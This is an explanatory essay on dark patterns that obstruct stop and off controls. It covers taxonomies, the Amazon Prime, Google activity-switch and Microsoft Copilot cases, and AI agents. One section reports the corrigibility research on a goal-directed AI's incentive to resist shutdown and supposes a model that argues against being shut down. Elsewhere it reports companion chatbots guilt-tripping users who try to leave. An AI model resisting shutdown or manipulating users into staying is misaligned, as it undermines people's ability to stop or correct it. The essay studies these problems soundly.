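# Dark patterns in AI agent software and the user's ability to turn agents off

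## Dark patterns, AI agents and the ability to correct them

A dark pattern is an interface design that deceives, steers or obstructs users against their own wishes, usually to the provider's benefit. A familiar example is a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to cancel. The term was first used for websites, and researchers have since applied it to games, phones, home devices and AI products, recently including AI agents. An agent is AI software that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It may edit and run code, fill in web forms or answer email while its user does something else. The user needs a stop control, which is a button or command that halts the agent during a task, and off controls, which are settings that disable an AI feature or one of its behaviours until the user turns it back on.

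*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), retells a case from *Nature*. A researcher turned off the "data consent" option in ChatGPT, and the system deleted their entire history, including two years of work. An agent's user has more to lose, including standing instructions, scheduled jobs, and connections to a mailbox or a code repository. A badly designed switch could remove all of these along with the one behaviour the user wanted to end.

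How often do companies hide, obstruct or complicate the controls for stopping an agent or switching off one of its behaviours, and are agent products moving in that direction? *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) instead examines how easily dark patterns on websites mislead the agents themselves.

### From a blog post to five strategies

Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer with a doctorate in cognitive science, proposed the term "dark patterns" in July 2010 while looking for examples to use in a conference talk. Brignull (2010) wrote in *Dark Patterns* that bad design normally comes from laziness or mistakes, and that designers already called such design "antipatterns". They had no word for design built carefully, with a sound grasp of psychology, to get people to do things they would not otherwise do. Brignull's examples included airlines that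 put insurance in the basket unasked and mailing lists that demand a long-forgotten password before anyone can unsubscribe. Brignull excluded outright scams and looked for techniques used by above-board companies, which also sell most AI agents.

A website followed, listing offenders and a dozen named types of dark pattern. One type, the "roach motel", is a situation that's easy to get into and hard to get out of. It is the closest precedent for an agent that resists being switched off.

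Some of Brignull's types described a context, some a tactic and some an outcome. In 2018 Gray, Kou and colleagues tried to put them in order in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*. Over two months they gathered 118 examples, 45 of them from social media, 40 from designers' blogs and most of the rest from news outlets and their own daily use of products. They sorted the examples by Brignull's types, found that the types overlapped, and then sorted the examples again into five strategies, based on the motive that each design seemed to serve. The examples from agent software in the last column below are invented, because the 2018 collection predates such products. Two of them involve an approval prompt, a request for the user's permission before an agent takes an action.

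| Strategy | What the design does | Example from the 2018 collection | Invented example from agent software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagging | Interrupts the user's task repeatedly with something else | Instagram asks to send notifications and offers only "Not Now" and "OK" | A coding agent asks at every launch whether it may drop its approval prompts, and "never" is not among the answers |
| Obstruction | Makes a process harder than it needs to be, so as to discourage an action | Stamps.com makes customers phone during business hours to close an account | One tap turns on an email agent's automatic replies; turning them off takes a form on the provider's website |
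| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays information that matters to the user | Salesforce.com puts consent to a data transfer in the way of unsubscribing from a newsletter | "Pause agent" halts the visible task while scheduled tasks go on running, which only a help page mentions |
| Interface interference | Favours some actions over others through layout, wording or defaults | The TuneUp installer shows "custom" installation in grey, as if it did not work | An approval prompt has a large coloured "Always allow" and a small grey "Deny" |
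| Forced action | Demands one action before it permits another | Windows 10 will not shut down or restart without installing a waiting update | The user must reconnect a mailbox to reach the setting that disconnects it |

Obstruction matters most for off controls, though it usually appears with other dark patterns. Stamps.com also hid the cancellation instructions among its frequently asked questions. In version 6 of Apple's iPhone software, ad tracking was on by default, the setting was in an obscure menu, and its wording left users unsure which position meant "off". Apple later moved the setting to a more sensible place and reworded it, so there had been no technical barrier to a clearer design.

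A real example appeared soon after AI products reached a mass market. Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, looked at how ChatGPT users could keep their conversations out of model training. A single switch in the settings menu controlled both training and chat history, so users who opted out of training with it also lost their history. To opt out of training but keep their history, users had to submit a separate form, which OpenAI linked from a help article. All but one of the participants found the switch, but none found the form.

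Later work has rearranged the five strategies without discarding them. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) merges taxonomies from academics, regulators and Brignull, 262 entries in the final count, into a three-level scheme of about 65 patterns. It makes nagging a form of forced action and replaces it with social engineering, which covers false urgency and claims about what other customers are doing. Under obstruction, the scheme has a branch for "adding steps", based partly on guidelines from European data-protection regulators. The guidelines describe a path to a privacy control that takes more steps than the path to the invasive option. The same comparison is useful for agents. Anyone with the product can measure path asymmetry, the number of steps needed to disable something compared with the number needed to enable it, without judging the designer's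 motives.

### Thirty-seven patterns for chatbots

CDT, a Washington nonprofit that works on digital civil liberties, published its taxonomy in May 2026. Joshi and colleagues worked deductively, starting with dark patterns that earlier researchers had named in all kinds of technology. They discarded those irrelevant to chatbots, worked out how each of the others could appear in a chatbot conversation, and then looked for signs of each in current products. They grouped the 37 remaining patterns under five headings: data and memory, misleading information, engagement, false emotional connection, and monetisation.

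This method yields a list of what could happen, and the evidence that it does happen varies considerably between entries. Some entries are based on press reports or lawsuits. Others are based on prompts that the researchers tried themselves and describe as indicative, since a chatbot may answer differently the next time. At least one entry had no known case in a chatbot.

Several of the patterns bear directly on leaving, deleting or disengaging:

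- *Difficult to Delete* covers accounts and data that users cannot easily remove. Google, for example, keeps some information about a person's use of its services until that person deletes the whole Google account, even after deleting the data from one product.
- *Coercion* makes users give something up, or threatens them with a loss, when they act against the provider's interest. The vanished ChatGPT history is the example in the report.
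- *Reduced Friction* makes the provider's preferred path the smooth one. ChatGPT's reminder to take a break had a large black button for "Keep chatting", while the way out was a line of plain text that read "This was helpful".
- *Confirm-shaming*, which the taxonomy pairs with *Agents Playing on Emotion*, uses guilt to hold on to a user who is trying to go.
- *Payment to Avoid Negative Consequences* would charge users to keep what they already have, such as a chatbot's stored memories. This is the entry without a known case.

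Confirm-shaming has the strongest quantitative evidence. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments by De Freitas and colleagues on companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI. When users tried to end a conversation, the chatbot responded with appeals to guilt or the fear of missing out in 37 percent of cases, and these replies increased engagement after the goodbye by as much as 14 times. However, people use these apps for company, and a coding agent has fewer opportunities to make such appeals.

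The taxonomy has a larger gap for agents, since none of its 37 entries describes a stop control on a running task. A chatbot's reply ends within seconds and the user can close the window, but an agent may keep working after the window is closed. Zinke-Wehlmann (2026), in a paper for a workshop on deceptive design, proposes dimensions for extending dark-pattern research to agentic systems, but the proposal is conceptual and includes no measurements.

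### Does a dark pattern need a culprit?

Brignull's original definition of dark patterns included intent, since it described a trick that someone had crafted. Gray and colleagues also included an "intent to dissuade" in their 2018 definition of obstruction. But the literature never settled on whether a dark pattern has to be intentional. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, 2021) compared 19 definitions from research papers, legislation and official reports. Eight required intent by the designer, and another eight did not mention the designer.

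There is a decent case for keeping intent in the definition of dark patterns. Without it, any clumsy menu that wastes a user's time could count as one, and Brignull's distinction between tricks and mistakes would disappear. Designers like to quote Hanlon's razor, the advice not to blame malice for what stupidity explains well enough. Blame and remedy also depend on intent, since deliberate deception calls for a penalty, while a bug only needs to be fixed.

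Outsiders can rarely see a designer's intent. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024) therefore set intent aside in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* and judge a design by its effects on people. The 2024 ontology by Gray and colleagues likewise includes designs that impair a user's free and informed choice "regardless of the designer's intent". Even Brignull had softened by 2013, when *A paraphrased transcript of my talk at SMX Munich 2013* described dark patterns as often the product of conversion-rate optimisation (the routine work of raising the share of visitors who buy or sign up) gone wrong in an unhealthy workplace. A company can therefore produce such a design without anyone intending to deceive.

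Intent is even harder to establish with chatbots and agents. A person or team chose to make a button grey, but a chatbot's plea to stay a little longer is generated by a model, and its causes are spread across training data, fine-tuning, the provider's hidden instructions and the user's own words. Joshi and colleagues accept that dark patterns can arise this way without any designer wanting them. They add that platforms differ in how many such patterns they show, which suggests that design choices still have an influence. That seems right, and it means a provider can't use lack of intent as an excuse indefinitely. It may not have intended its chatbot's first attempt to make a user feel guilty for leaving, but it can read the complaints, measure the behaviour and train against it.

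Effect is the better criterion for finding dark patterns because anyone can observe it, but motive and knowledge still matter when deciding what kind of problem an obstructed control is. A workable test needs both, and *Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) offers a good base for one. It sets two conditions: the feature fails to do something that the standard version would do, and the difference benefits the owner to the user's detriment. A standard off control disables the behaviour it names, takes nothing unrelated away from the user, and stays as the user left it after updates, new devices or changes of plan.

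When a control falls short of that standard, the classification depends first on whether the provider gains from the shortfall. If the provider gains nothing, the shortfall is most likely a *defect*. If the provider does gain, it is *commercial friction* when the product describes the control accurately and only makes the choice the provider does not want slower, more expensive or harder to find. It is *deception* when the provider knew that the product misrepresented the control or concealed what it does. Internal documents can prove that knowledge, and a false label that remains after a year of complaints is weaker evidence of it.

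Some defects benefit the provider. If an update turns an AI feature back on, the provider gains usage whether it planned the change or migrated settings incorrectly, and the two cases look identical on the day of the update. The best guide to which one occurred is how the provider responds once users report the problem. Until that is known, the case should be labelled "undetermined". Gray and colleagues raised the same issue in 2018 when they asked whether designers become culpable once they learn of a harmful effect.

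The 2023 ChatGPT switch counts as commercial friction. Users who refused training lost an unrelated feature, OpenAI gained data to train on, and the help article described the arrangement truthfully. The separate form also shows that training and history could be separated, so OpenAI cannot defend the design as a technical necessity. The researcher's lost history is harder to classify. Joshi and colleagues classify it as Coercion, but the threat of a loss cannot deter users who don't know about it. If the screen showed a clear warning before the click, the design was harsh friction. If it didn't, a defect is more likely, since a company gains nothing obvious from deleting a customer's work.

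### Corrigible models, uncorrectable products

AI safety researchers call the ability to correct a machine corrigibility, a term that Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong introduced in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite a goal-directed system's default incentives to resist. A system makes no further progress on its task once it is switched off, so almost any task gives it some reason to stay on, even if it has no malice or survival instinct.

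Soares and colleagues set four requirements for a corrigible system. It must tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or shut it down. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It must repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

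Soares and colleagues studied a simple model in which an agent maximises one utility function, U<sub>N</sub>, until somebody presses its shutdown button, and then another, U<sub>S</sub>, which rewards shutting down. The agent has a reason to keep the button from being pressed if it expects to score higher under U<sub>N</sub>, and to get it pressed if it expects to score higher under U<sub>S</sub>. They examined ways of balancing the two functions so that the agent would be indifferent to the button, and found none that met all their conditions.

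The whole analysis concerns the agent's disposition. It assumes that there is a button, that the overseers know where it is, and that pressing it sends a signal the agent receives. Programmers in a laboratory can usually count on that, but a customer has only the controls that the product team chose to ship. Practical corrigibility is an ordinary user's ability to stop or change an agent through the product as shipped, whatever the model's disposition.

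An agent can be hard to stop even when its model obeys every stop request as soon as it receives one. In an invented example, a user asks a browser agent with such a model to book a train, sees it pick the wrong date and wants it to quit. The stop button is in a side panel that closes whenever the agent opens a new tab. The user types "stop" into the chat box instead, but the app holds new messages until the current step, the payment, has finished. The model then reads the message and halts at once. The user cancels the ticket, but the next morning an automatic retry, on by default, books it again. The setting that turns off retries is on the provider's website, not in the app.

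The model in this story never resisted, deceived anyone or ignored an instruction that had reached it. Arguably, it should have reported the missing button under the condition about broken safety measures, but a model that receives only text and web pages cannot know that a panel has closed. Safety tests of the model would find nothing wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues make the general point that such tests leave out the interface through which most people use an AI system. They also borrow a more precise vocabulary from design theory, in which an interface can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. In these terms, the booking app allows its user to stop the agent but discourages it at every step.

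A user may also be able to turn off an agent whose model is not corrigible. A model that argued against every shutdown request would fail any test of corrigibility, but its user could still halt it immediately if the product had a button that ended the process and revoked the agent's access without going through the model.

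## Amazon's cancellation process and Google's activity switch

Courts have heard few disputes about AI agents so far, and the best-documented off controls are in older consumer products. Two American cases are especially useful because they revealed internal documents that help show whether each company knew what its design did. Amazon made cancelling Prime slow. About 98 million people turned off a Google privacy setting, but Google kept collecting some of the data they thought it controlled.

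### Leaving Prime, page by page

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, a membership that combines fast delivery with video and music. Prime cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year at the time. The FTC alleged that Amazon signed people up without their consent and made it hard for them to cancel. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), which added three executives as defendants, describes the cancellation process most fully.

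Amazon's name for the process was Iliad, which the FTC took as a reference to Homer's epic about the long, arduous Trojan War. Amazon launched it in 2016 and left it largely unchanged in the United States until about April 2023. A customer could join Prime with one or two clicks. Leaving on a desktop computer took at least six clicks over four pages, with fifteen options along the way. The customer first had to open the "Account & Lists" menu and pick the eleventh item in its third column. The four pages then came in this order:

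1. *The membership page.* A "Manage Membership" button opened three options. The first two let customers share their benefits with the household or ask for a reminder before the next charge. The third was "End Membership", which did not end the membership but opened the next page.
2. *The look back.* Amazon showed customers a summary of their "journey with Prime", with links to start shopping, watching or listening. Each link took the customer out of the cancellation process. At the bottom were "Remind Me Later", "Continue to Cancel" and "Keep My Benefits", and only the middle button led onward.
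3. *The cheaper plans.* Amazon offered annual billing and discounts for students and people on government assistance. A warning icon stood beside a notice about what the customer would lose. The same three choices followed.
4. *The decision.* This page had five buttons. Two were the familiar reminder and the option to keep the membership. A third paused it, which stopped the charges but let a single click restart them, and Amazon regularly sent paused members promotions to encourage that click. A fourth let the membership run to the end of the billing period, without a refund. Only the last button, "End Now", cancelled at once and refunded the unused part of the period.

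On a phone, the process took at least eight clicks over eight pages. People who had joined through Amazon's television devices could not cancel on those devices. Customers who typed "cancel membership" into Amazon's search bar got a link called "End Your Amazon Prime Membership". It opened a page with a button labelled "End Your Prime Membership", and that button opened Iliad. When customers contacted customer service, Amazon required staff to steer them to the same online process.

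A determined customer could probably make the six clicks in a minute or two, but that count doesn't include finding the right menu item. A wrong click could also interrupt the cancellation, since most of the other buttons and links took the customer out of the process with the membership still running. By the last page, a customer had seen the offer of a reminder four times.

Some of this had a legitimate use. A confirmation step protects people from cancelling by accident, and someone who is leaving because of the price may be glad to hear about a student discount. A single page could have done both, though. Cancellations fell by 14 percent after Amazon introduced Iliad, according to leaked documents first reported by Insider and cited in Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*. That figure doesn't separate customers who changed their minds from those who gave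 up.

The FTC calculated a better measure, which was the share of subscribers who used no Prime service in the thirty days after they entered Iliad in 2020 and did not cancel. People who had decided the benefits were worth keeping would presumably have used some of them. The public version of the complaint omits that share.

### Why clearer designs kept losing

Amazon judged Iliad by the number of cancellations it prevented, according to the FTC. Staff developed simpler versions, but the executives did not adopt them. In December 2020 an internal team, the Clarity Working Group, presented a memo to Jamil Ghani, the vice president who ran Prime. The team had found that customers struggled to find the cancellation process, and that some left it early because they wrongly thought they had already cancelled. Amazon kept Iliad in place for more than two years after that.

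The best-known internal remarks concern the other half of the case, how Amazon sold Prime. When the FTC announced its settlement with Amazon, it quoted comments from company documents, including "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world" and one that described leading customers into unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer". These remarks show that people inside Amazon were uneasy about its sales practices, but they are weak evidence about the cancellation pages. The Clarity Working Group's findings are better evidence for that part of the case.

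The sign-up documents show how a company can keep a design that its own staff criticise. Amazon evaluated the Prime department largely on subscriber numbers, and a separate design department partly on how many customer "frustrations" it removed. The design department wanted a clearer sign-up page, and in 2018 staff tested one on a small group of customers. They replaced a button that offered free two-day shipping with one that mentioned a free trial, and changed the link to decline from "Continue without fast, free shipping" to "No Thanks". Subscriptions fell, and the Prime department ended the project.

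The dispute went to senior executives in June 2019. Neil Lindsay, who then ran Prime, raised the idea of making it as easy to decline Prime as to join, which he called "scary". Russell Grandinetti, who had authority over both departments, told staff to improve the page only "while not hurting signups". In September 2020 Amazon introduced a clearer page in the United States. By November Prime was clearly going to miss its financial goals, and in December Ghani and Lindsay agreed to bring back the old version permanently. According to the FTC, staff persuaded the company to try clearer designs four times between 2018 and 2021, and its leaders ordered the changes reversed each time.

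Amazon staff had judged each new design by comparing its effect on sign-ups and paid members with that of the existing page. An internal memorandum from 2020 identified the flaw in this method. If the existing page enrolled some people by mistake, they counted towards its success, and a page that prevented the mistakes looked like a failure. Iliad's measure had the same weakness, since it counted a customer who gave up on cancelling the same as one who was glad to stay.

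A product can move a long way towards dark patterns like this without anyone deciding to deceive, which is called drift here. Drift could excuse Amazon only while its leaders did not know what the tests were rewarding. According to the FTC, they had known about accidental sign-ups since at least 2018 and about the confusion over cancelling since at least December 2020.

Most of Iliad fits the description of commercial friction. The "Continue to Cancel" button did continue to the next step, and the process was long, with many ways to leave before cancelling. The "End Membership" button is harder to excuse, because clicking it did not end the membership. Many websites use such labels on a first step, and most customers who reached the next page would have realised that they had not finished. But once Amazon had heard that some customers left thinking they had cancelled, keeping the label came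 close to deception.

### A settlement, but no general rule

The FTC relied mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). The law covers "negative option" sales, in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying. It requires sellers to disclose the terms, get consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC's *Stipulated Final Order* records that on September 17, 2025, the court held that Amazon had violated ROSCA by taking billing details before it disclosed all the terms.

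The court did not decide whether Amazon's cancellation process was simple. The law firm Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) explains that the judge saw a factual dispute, because selecting "End Membership" did not end the membership and customers had to reaffirm their choice three more times. The trial began on September 22, but the two sides settled within the week, before a jury could resolve the dispute.

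Amazon maintained that it had followed the law. In 2023 a spokesperson told Vice that the FTC's claims were "false on the facts", and the company neither admitted nor denied them when it settled, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Amazon had changed the cancellation process before the FTC sued, but the FTC attributed the change to pressure from its investigation. MediaPost reported that the agency still counted five clicks to cancel on a desktop and six on a phone. The earlier process had taken six clicks on a desktop and eight on a phone.

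Under the settlement, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty, the largest ever in a case about breaking an FTC rule, and to refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million people, or about $43 each on average. The cancellation process had run for roughly seven years. Prime fees brought in $25 billion a year by the FTC's 2023 figure, so the $2.5 billion total equals about five weeks of fees.

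The conditions on future designs may matter more than the money. Amazon must give customers a clear button for declining Prime and let them cancel by the same method they used to join, through a process that is not difficult, costly or time-consuming. National Law Review reported that the order's terms will shape Amazon's operations for the next decade. The same-method condition helps people who joined through a television and could not leave through it, but it does not limit the number of steps. If customers could join in one click and leave in five on the same website, the dispute would be over whether five clicks is "difficult".

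These conditions apply only to Amazon. The FTC had tried to write a rule for all companies by expanding its 1973 Negative Option Rule, which covers little more than product-of-the-month clubs. In October 2024 it finalised a much broader "click to cancel" rule that would have covered free trials and automatic renewals. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the rule in July 2025, shortly before it would have taken effect. Public Citizen's *FTC restarts rulemaking on subscription practices* gives this history.

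The court's objection was procedural. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking Process* (2026), the FTC had not adequately completed a preliminary analysis that the law requires for such rules. The decision restored the narrow 1973 version of the rule, but it did not establish that a click-to-cancel rule would be unlawful in itself.

On March 11, 2026, the FTC started again with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which an agency uses to ask for views before it drafts a rule. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) points out that the notice has no proposed text and that the FTC asks in it whether a new rule is necessary. Comments were due by April 13. AGG's *FTC Negative Option Rulemaking Resumes in 2026* (2026) lists a pair of questions about how long people take, on average, to enrol in a negative option plan and to cancel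 it. The FTC would still have to propose a text and take comments on it before a new rule could bind anyone. Until then, it has to rely on ROSCA and its general powers against unfair and deceptive practices, although California and the European Union have their own rules.

### A switch that left some collection running

The Google case began in 2020, when Anibal Rodriguez and other users sued over a setting called Web & App Activity. Part of this setting covers Chrome history and activity on sites, apps and devices that use Google services. Many companies' apps include Google's analytics code, which sends Google information about how people use those apps. The plaintiffs argued that Google kept collecting this information after users turned the setting off, despite promising to stop. Their class included about 98 million users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million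 Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial*. The class period ran from July 2016 to September 2024.

Google did not dispute that it collected some data with the setting off. It kept this data in anonymised form, outside users' accounts, and used it to measure whether advertisements worked, for instance by checking whether an ad had led to a purchase. Google argued that users had consented to this because its disclosures said they could control what it saved "in your Google Account". In its view, that wording made clear that the switch did not govern data kept anywhere else.

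The wording was accurate in a narrow sense, but it warned only readers who could work out that Google kept a second store of data that the switch did not affect. Judge Richard Seeborg of the US District Court for the Northern District of California suggested in his *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (2026) that this was a reason for the jury's decision. The plaintiffs also had a Google-commissioned survey in which participants expected that turning the setting off would stop Google from saving their activity. One employee wrote that the disclosures gave users a "false sense of security" and called the wording "very deceptive". Another internal document described the disclosures as "intentionally vague".

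In September 2025 the jury found Google liable for invasion of privacy and for intrusion upon seclusion, a related claim under California law. It awarded $425,651,947, about $4 per person and far below the $31 billion the plaintiffs had requested. One juror explained the panel's approach in Bloomberg Government's *Google's Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms*: "We tried to put ourselves in the shoes of an average user." Google responded that the verdict was based on a misunderstanding of how its products work.

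The jury rejected the plaintiffs' claim under California's computer-access law and awarded no punitive damages. It also found that the plaintiffs had not adequately proved "malice, oppression or fraud", MLex reported. The design could still be deceptive in the sense used here, which requires knowledge but not malice. The survey and the employees' comments are good evidence that people at Google knew. They are stronger evidence than anything the FTC published about Iliad, where customers could at least see that there was another page.

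The harm from the data itself is less clear. Rodriguez testified that it was "not a big deal" if the retailer Target's app shared information with Google. He objected much more strongly to sharing by apps for managing sleep apnoea, watching his home cameras and looking for work. Google later used this testimony to argue that the court should dissolve the class because each user's complaint depended on the apps they had installed.

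Seeborg refused in January 2026, because the plaintiffs' central objection was that Google had collected data after telling users it would not. In the same order, he denied the plaintiffs' request for another $2.36 billion, their estimate of Google's profits from the practice, and declined to order Google to stop collecting the data. He reasoned that the collection was not unlawful by itself, and that Google had broken the law by misdescribing it but had rewritten the description since the trial. The settings page now warns users that Google can still gather and use information not linked to their account, whichever way they set the switches.

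As a result, users who turn off Web & App Activity now have better information but no more control over data collection than before. The new text largely cures the deception, though the plaintiffs complained that it was still vague because it described what Google "can" collect, not what it will. Seeborg thought it was clear enough that Google might or might not collect the data, "but either way, the user has no say."

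In late August 2026, the court rejected Google's second request to throw out the verdict. Google had argued that collecting de-identified data could not be highly offensive, and cited an appeals-court decision in favour of Microsoft over similar analytics. Seeborg answered that nobody had accused Microsoft of misleading its users, according to Shopifreaks' *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (2026). Google filed a notice of appeal on September 21, as MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026) reported, so the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, could still overturn the award.

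Google had already faced similar complaints about location data. In 2022 it agreed to pay 40 states $391.5 million. The states had alleged that Google kept recording the movements of people who had turned off the Location History setting, partly because Web & App Activity also stored location and was on by default. Users who wanted to stop the recording had to turn off this second setting too, and many did not know about it. A separate class action over location data ended in a $62 million settlement that pays lawyers and outside organisations but no individual users. The Ninth Circuit upheld it in August 2026, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts*.

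### Counting steps and testing scope in agents

Neither case involved an AI agent, so they can't show how often agent products have the same faults. They do show that a control can fail in two independent ways. It can be hard to reach, like Prime cancellation, or it can do less than users think, like Google's Web & App Activity switch. A test for one fault can miss the other. Anyone with a Prime account could have counted the clicks in 2016 and seen that cancelling took more than joining, but counting clicks would not have revealed the problem with Google's switch.

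To check what a switch covers, a tester has to list everything the product does, turn the switch off and see what continues. Google's users could not check this themselves, because nothing on their screens showed that the data was still flowing. Some of an agent's activity is easier to notice, such as a sent email or a changed file, but some leaves no visible trace. Suppose an email agent has a switch labelled "Turn off assistant in this mailbox". With the switch off, the agent stops writing replies, but it still reads incoming messages to update its memory and still runs a weekly task in the user's calendar. The label is accurate in the same narrow way as "saved in your Google Account", because users have to guess that the assistant also works elsewhere.

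Counting steps is simpler, but the tester has to choose the right endpoint. Iliad's last page had five buttons, and only one ended the membership immediately. An agent's stop dialog might similarly offer to pause, finish the current step or stop now. A tester should count the steps to the choice that halts the work and note how many of the other choices leave the agent running.

The acceptable number of steps also depends on what can happen before the user finishes them. A monthly Prime customer who gave up halfway through cancelling faced another $14.99 charge, which Amazon could refund. An agent may send a message or delete a file while its user looks for the right button, and a refund will not undo that. One confirmation page is reasonable for an off control that would erase saved work, but hard to justify for a stop control.

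Fixing one fault can make the other worse. If a provider adds a screen to explain exactly what a switch leaves running, the description becomes honest but the process gets longer. It is usually better to make the switch turn off everything its short label implies, because there is then little left to explain.

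## Microsoft 365 and the plan without Copilot

Prime customers could at least see that they could leave. Many Australian subscribers to Microsoft 365, which includes Word, Excel and Outlook, may not have known that they could refuse its AI assistant, Copilot, and keep the rest. Copilot drafts text, analyses spreadsheets and summarises email. In October 2024 Microsoft added it to home subscriptions and raised the price. Existing subscribers could switch to a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but Microsoft did not mention that plan in its emails about the change. This is the closest regulators have come to addressing whether people can refuse an AI assistant, though none has reached a finding yet.

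### Two choices in the email, a third behind "Cancel"

Microsoft announced the change on October 31, 2024, in a blog post for Australia, New Zealand and four Asian markets. Subscribers would get Copilot automatically when they updated their apps, and would pay more from their next renewal. Microsoft said the increase reflected value added over the past decade. In Australia, an annual Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159, or about 45 percent more, and a Family plan from A$139 to A$179, or 29 percent more. A Family plan covers up to six people, but only the subscription's owner could use Copilot.

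Microsoft then sent two emails that later became central to a lawsuit by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator. The ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025), the court document outlining its claims, describes both. Microsoft sent the first to about 2.7 million people with automatic renewal, at least 30 days before renewal. It said they would pay the new price unless they cancelled or turned off recurring billing, and that by continuing they would keep their storage, security features and "AI-powered features". The second email, sent a week before renewal, again gave cancelling as the way to avoid the higher charge.

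To find the Classic plan, subscribers had to open the subscriptions page of their Microsoft account and select "Cancel subscription". The offer appeared on a later page. Microsoft's online store didn't list the plan. Microsoft eventually published instructions for switching, which use the same "Cancel subscription" button. In them, Microsoft also warns that people who subscribed through Apple, Google or some retailers might not be able to switch.

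Subscribers discovered the plan by accident. Information Age's *Aussies push back against Microsoft 365 price hikes* reports that after one subscriber posted the price email on Reddit, another described a "work around", which was to start cancelling and wait for the cheaper offer. The ACCC learned of the plan from complaints like these, made on forums and to its information line.

Microsoft was more open when it extended the change to most of the world in January 2025. Microsoft (2025) told existing subscribers that they could switch to a Classic plan "for a limited time" and that it was adding settings to disable Copilot inside the apps. Australians could read that announcement too, but their emails did not change. The ACCC gives the example of a subscriber who got the second email on April 13, 2025. It still did not mention Classic, and the subscription renewed six days later at A$159.

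### What the ACCC alleges and what Microsoft admits

The ACCC sued Microsoft Corporation and its Australian subsidiary in the Federal Court on October 27, 2025. It alleges that Microsoft misled subscribers into believing that they had to either accept Copilot and pay more or cancel. It also alleges that Microsoft hid the Classic plan in the cancellation process to limit how many people chose it, because it knew that many consumers were sceptical of Copilot.

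The allegation of intent is the least supported so far. The Federal Trade Commission's complaint against Amazon drew on years of internal memos, but the ACCC's concise statement quotes none. That may only reflect the stage of the case, since a concise statement sets out claims before the parties present evidence. For each breach, the court could impose a penalty of up to A$50 million or three times the benefit Microsoft gained, whichever is greater. If the court cannot work out the benefit, it can use 30 percent of the company's turnover during the breach instead.

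Microsoft first said it was reviewing the claim. On November 6, ten days after the ACCC filed, it apologised, writing that "we could have been clearer about the availability of a non-AI enabled offering" and that it had fallen short of its standards (Microsoft, 2025). It emailed subscribers a plain description of both plans and their prices. Anyone who switched to Classic by December 31, 2025, would get back the difference in price since their first renewal after November 30, 2024. An annual Personal subscriber who had renewed once at the higher price would get back A$50. Microsoft published a matching apology to subscribers in New Zealand.

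iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* put the possible cost at up to A$175 million if a large share of customers switched. The actual number would be useful evidence. It would give a rough idea of how many people had stayed on the dearer plan because they knew of no other, although the refund was itself a new reason to switch.

Some of Microsoft's emails about the offer contained a wrong link, which the company said it was fixing, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes to 2.7 million misled users*. People who had already cancelled outright to avoid the increase got nothing, because the refund required a current subscription. Office Watch's *Last Chance* (2025) quotes a notice on one of Microsoft's pages that subscribers in Australia and New Zealand could not switch to Classic after December 31, which gave most Australians less than eight weeks to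 choose after Microsoft had clearly explained the option.

The lawsuit continued after Microsoft apologised. The ACCC welcomed the refunds but had not agreed to a settlement, according to *Hidden Choices* (2025) by the law firm Maddocks, and it still wants penalties and compensation. Microsoft has since filed a defence, which Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026) summarises. Microsoft accepts that it sent the emails and published the blog post in the terms the ACCC alleges, and that none of them mentioned Classic. The dispute is therefore about what the omission meant to an ordinary reader.

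Microsoft makes four main arguments on that question:

- *Subscriptions change.* Customers who subscribe to software expect new features to arrive, so Copilot was a normal development of the product they already had. Microsoft adds that these were its first price rises for the plans since it introduced them in Australia in about 2013 and 2014, apart from currency adjustments.
- *Classic was a retention offer.* Microsoft describes it as a static, temporary product for people who had already started to leave. It would get no further AI updates and would eventually disappear, so the cancellation process was the right place for it.
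- *The emails pointed to more options.* The first included a link to learn how to manage a subscription, "including how to cancel".
- *The information was public.* From January 2025, a blog post and a support article described the Classic plans.

The retention argument has some merit. Companies often offer a discount to a customer who is about to leave, and nobody expects them to advertise it to everyone else. But a retention offer is normally a concession on the current product, and Classic was roughly the plan these subscribers already had before Microsoft changed it. The argument about public information is weaker. It doesn't apply to the emails sent before January 2025, and someone who has just received a personal notice of their choices has little reason to search a company blog for others.

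The law firm Maddocks reaches a similar view and expects Microsoft's main arguments to face "real headwinds". Australian courts judge such messages by the overall impression they leave on an ordinary consumer, and a later correction elsewhere does not necessarily correct a misleading impression. Maddocks published this prediction in July 2026, when the case was still undecided.

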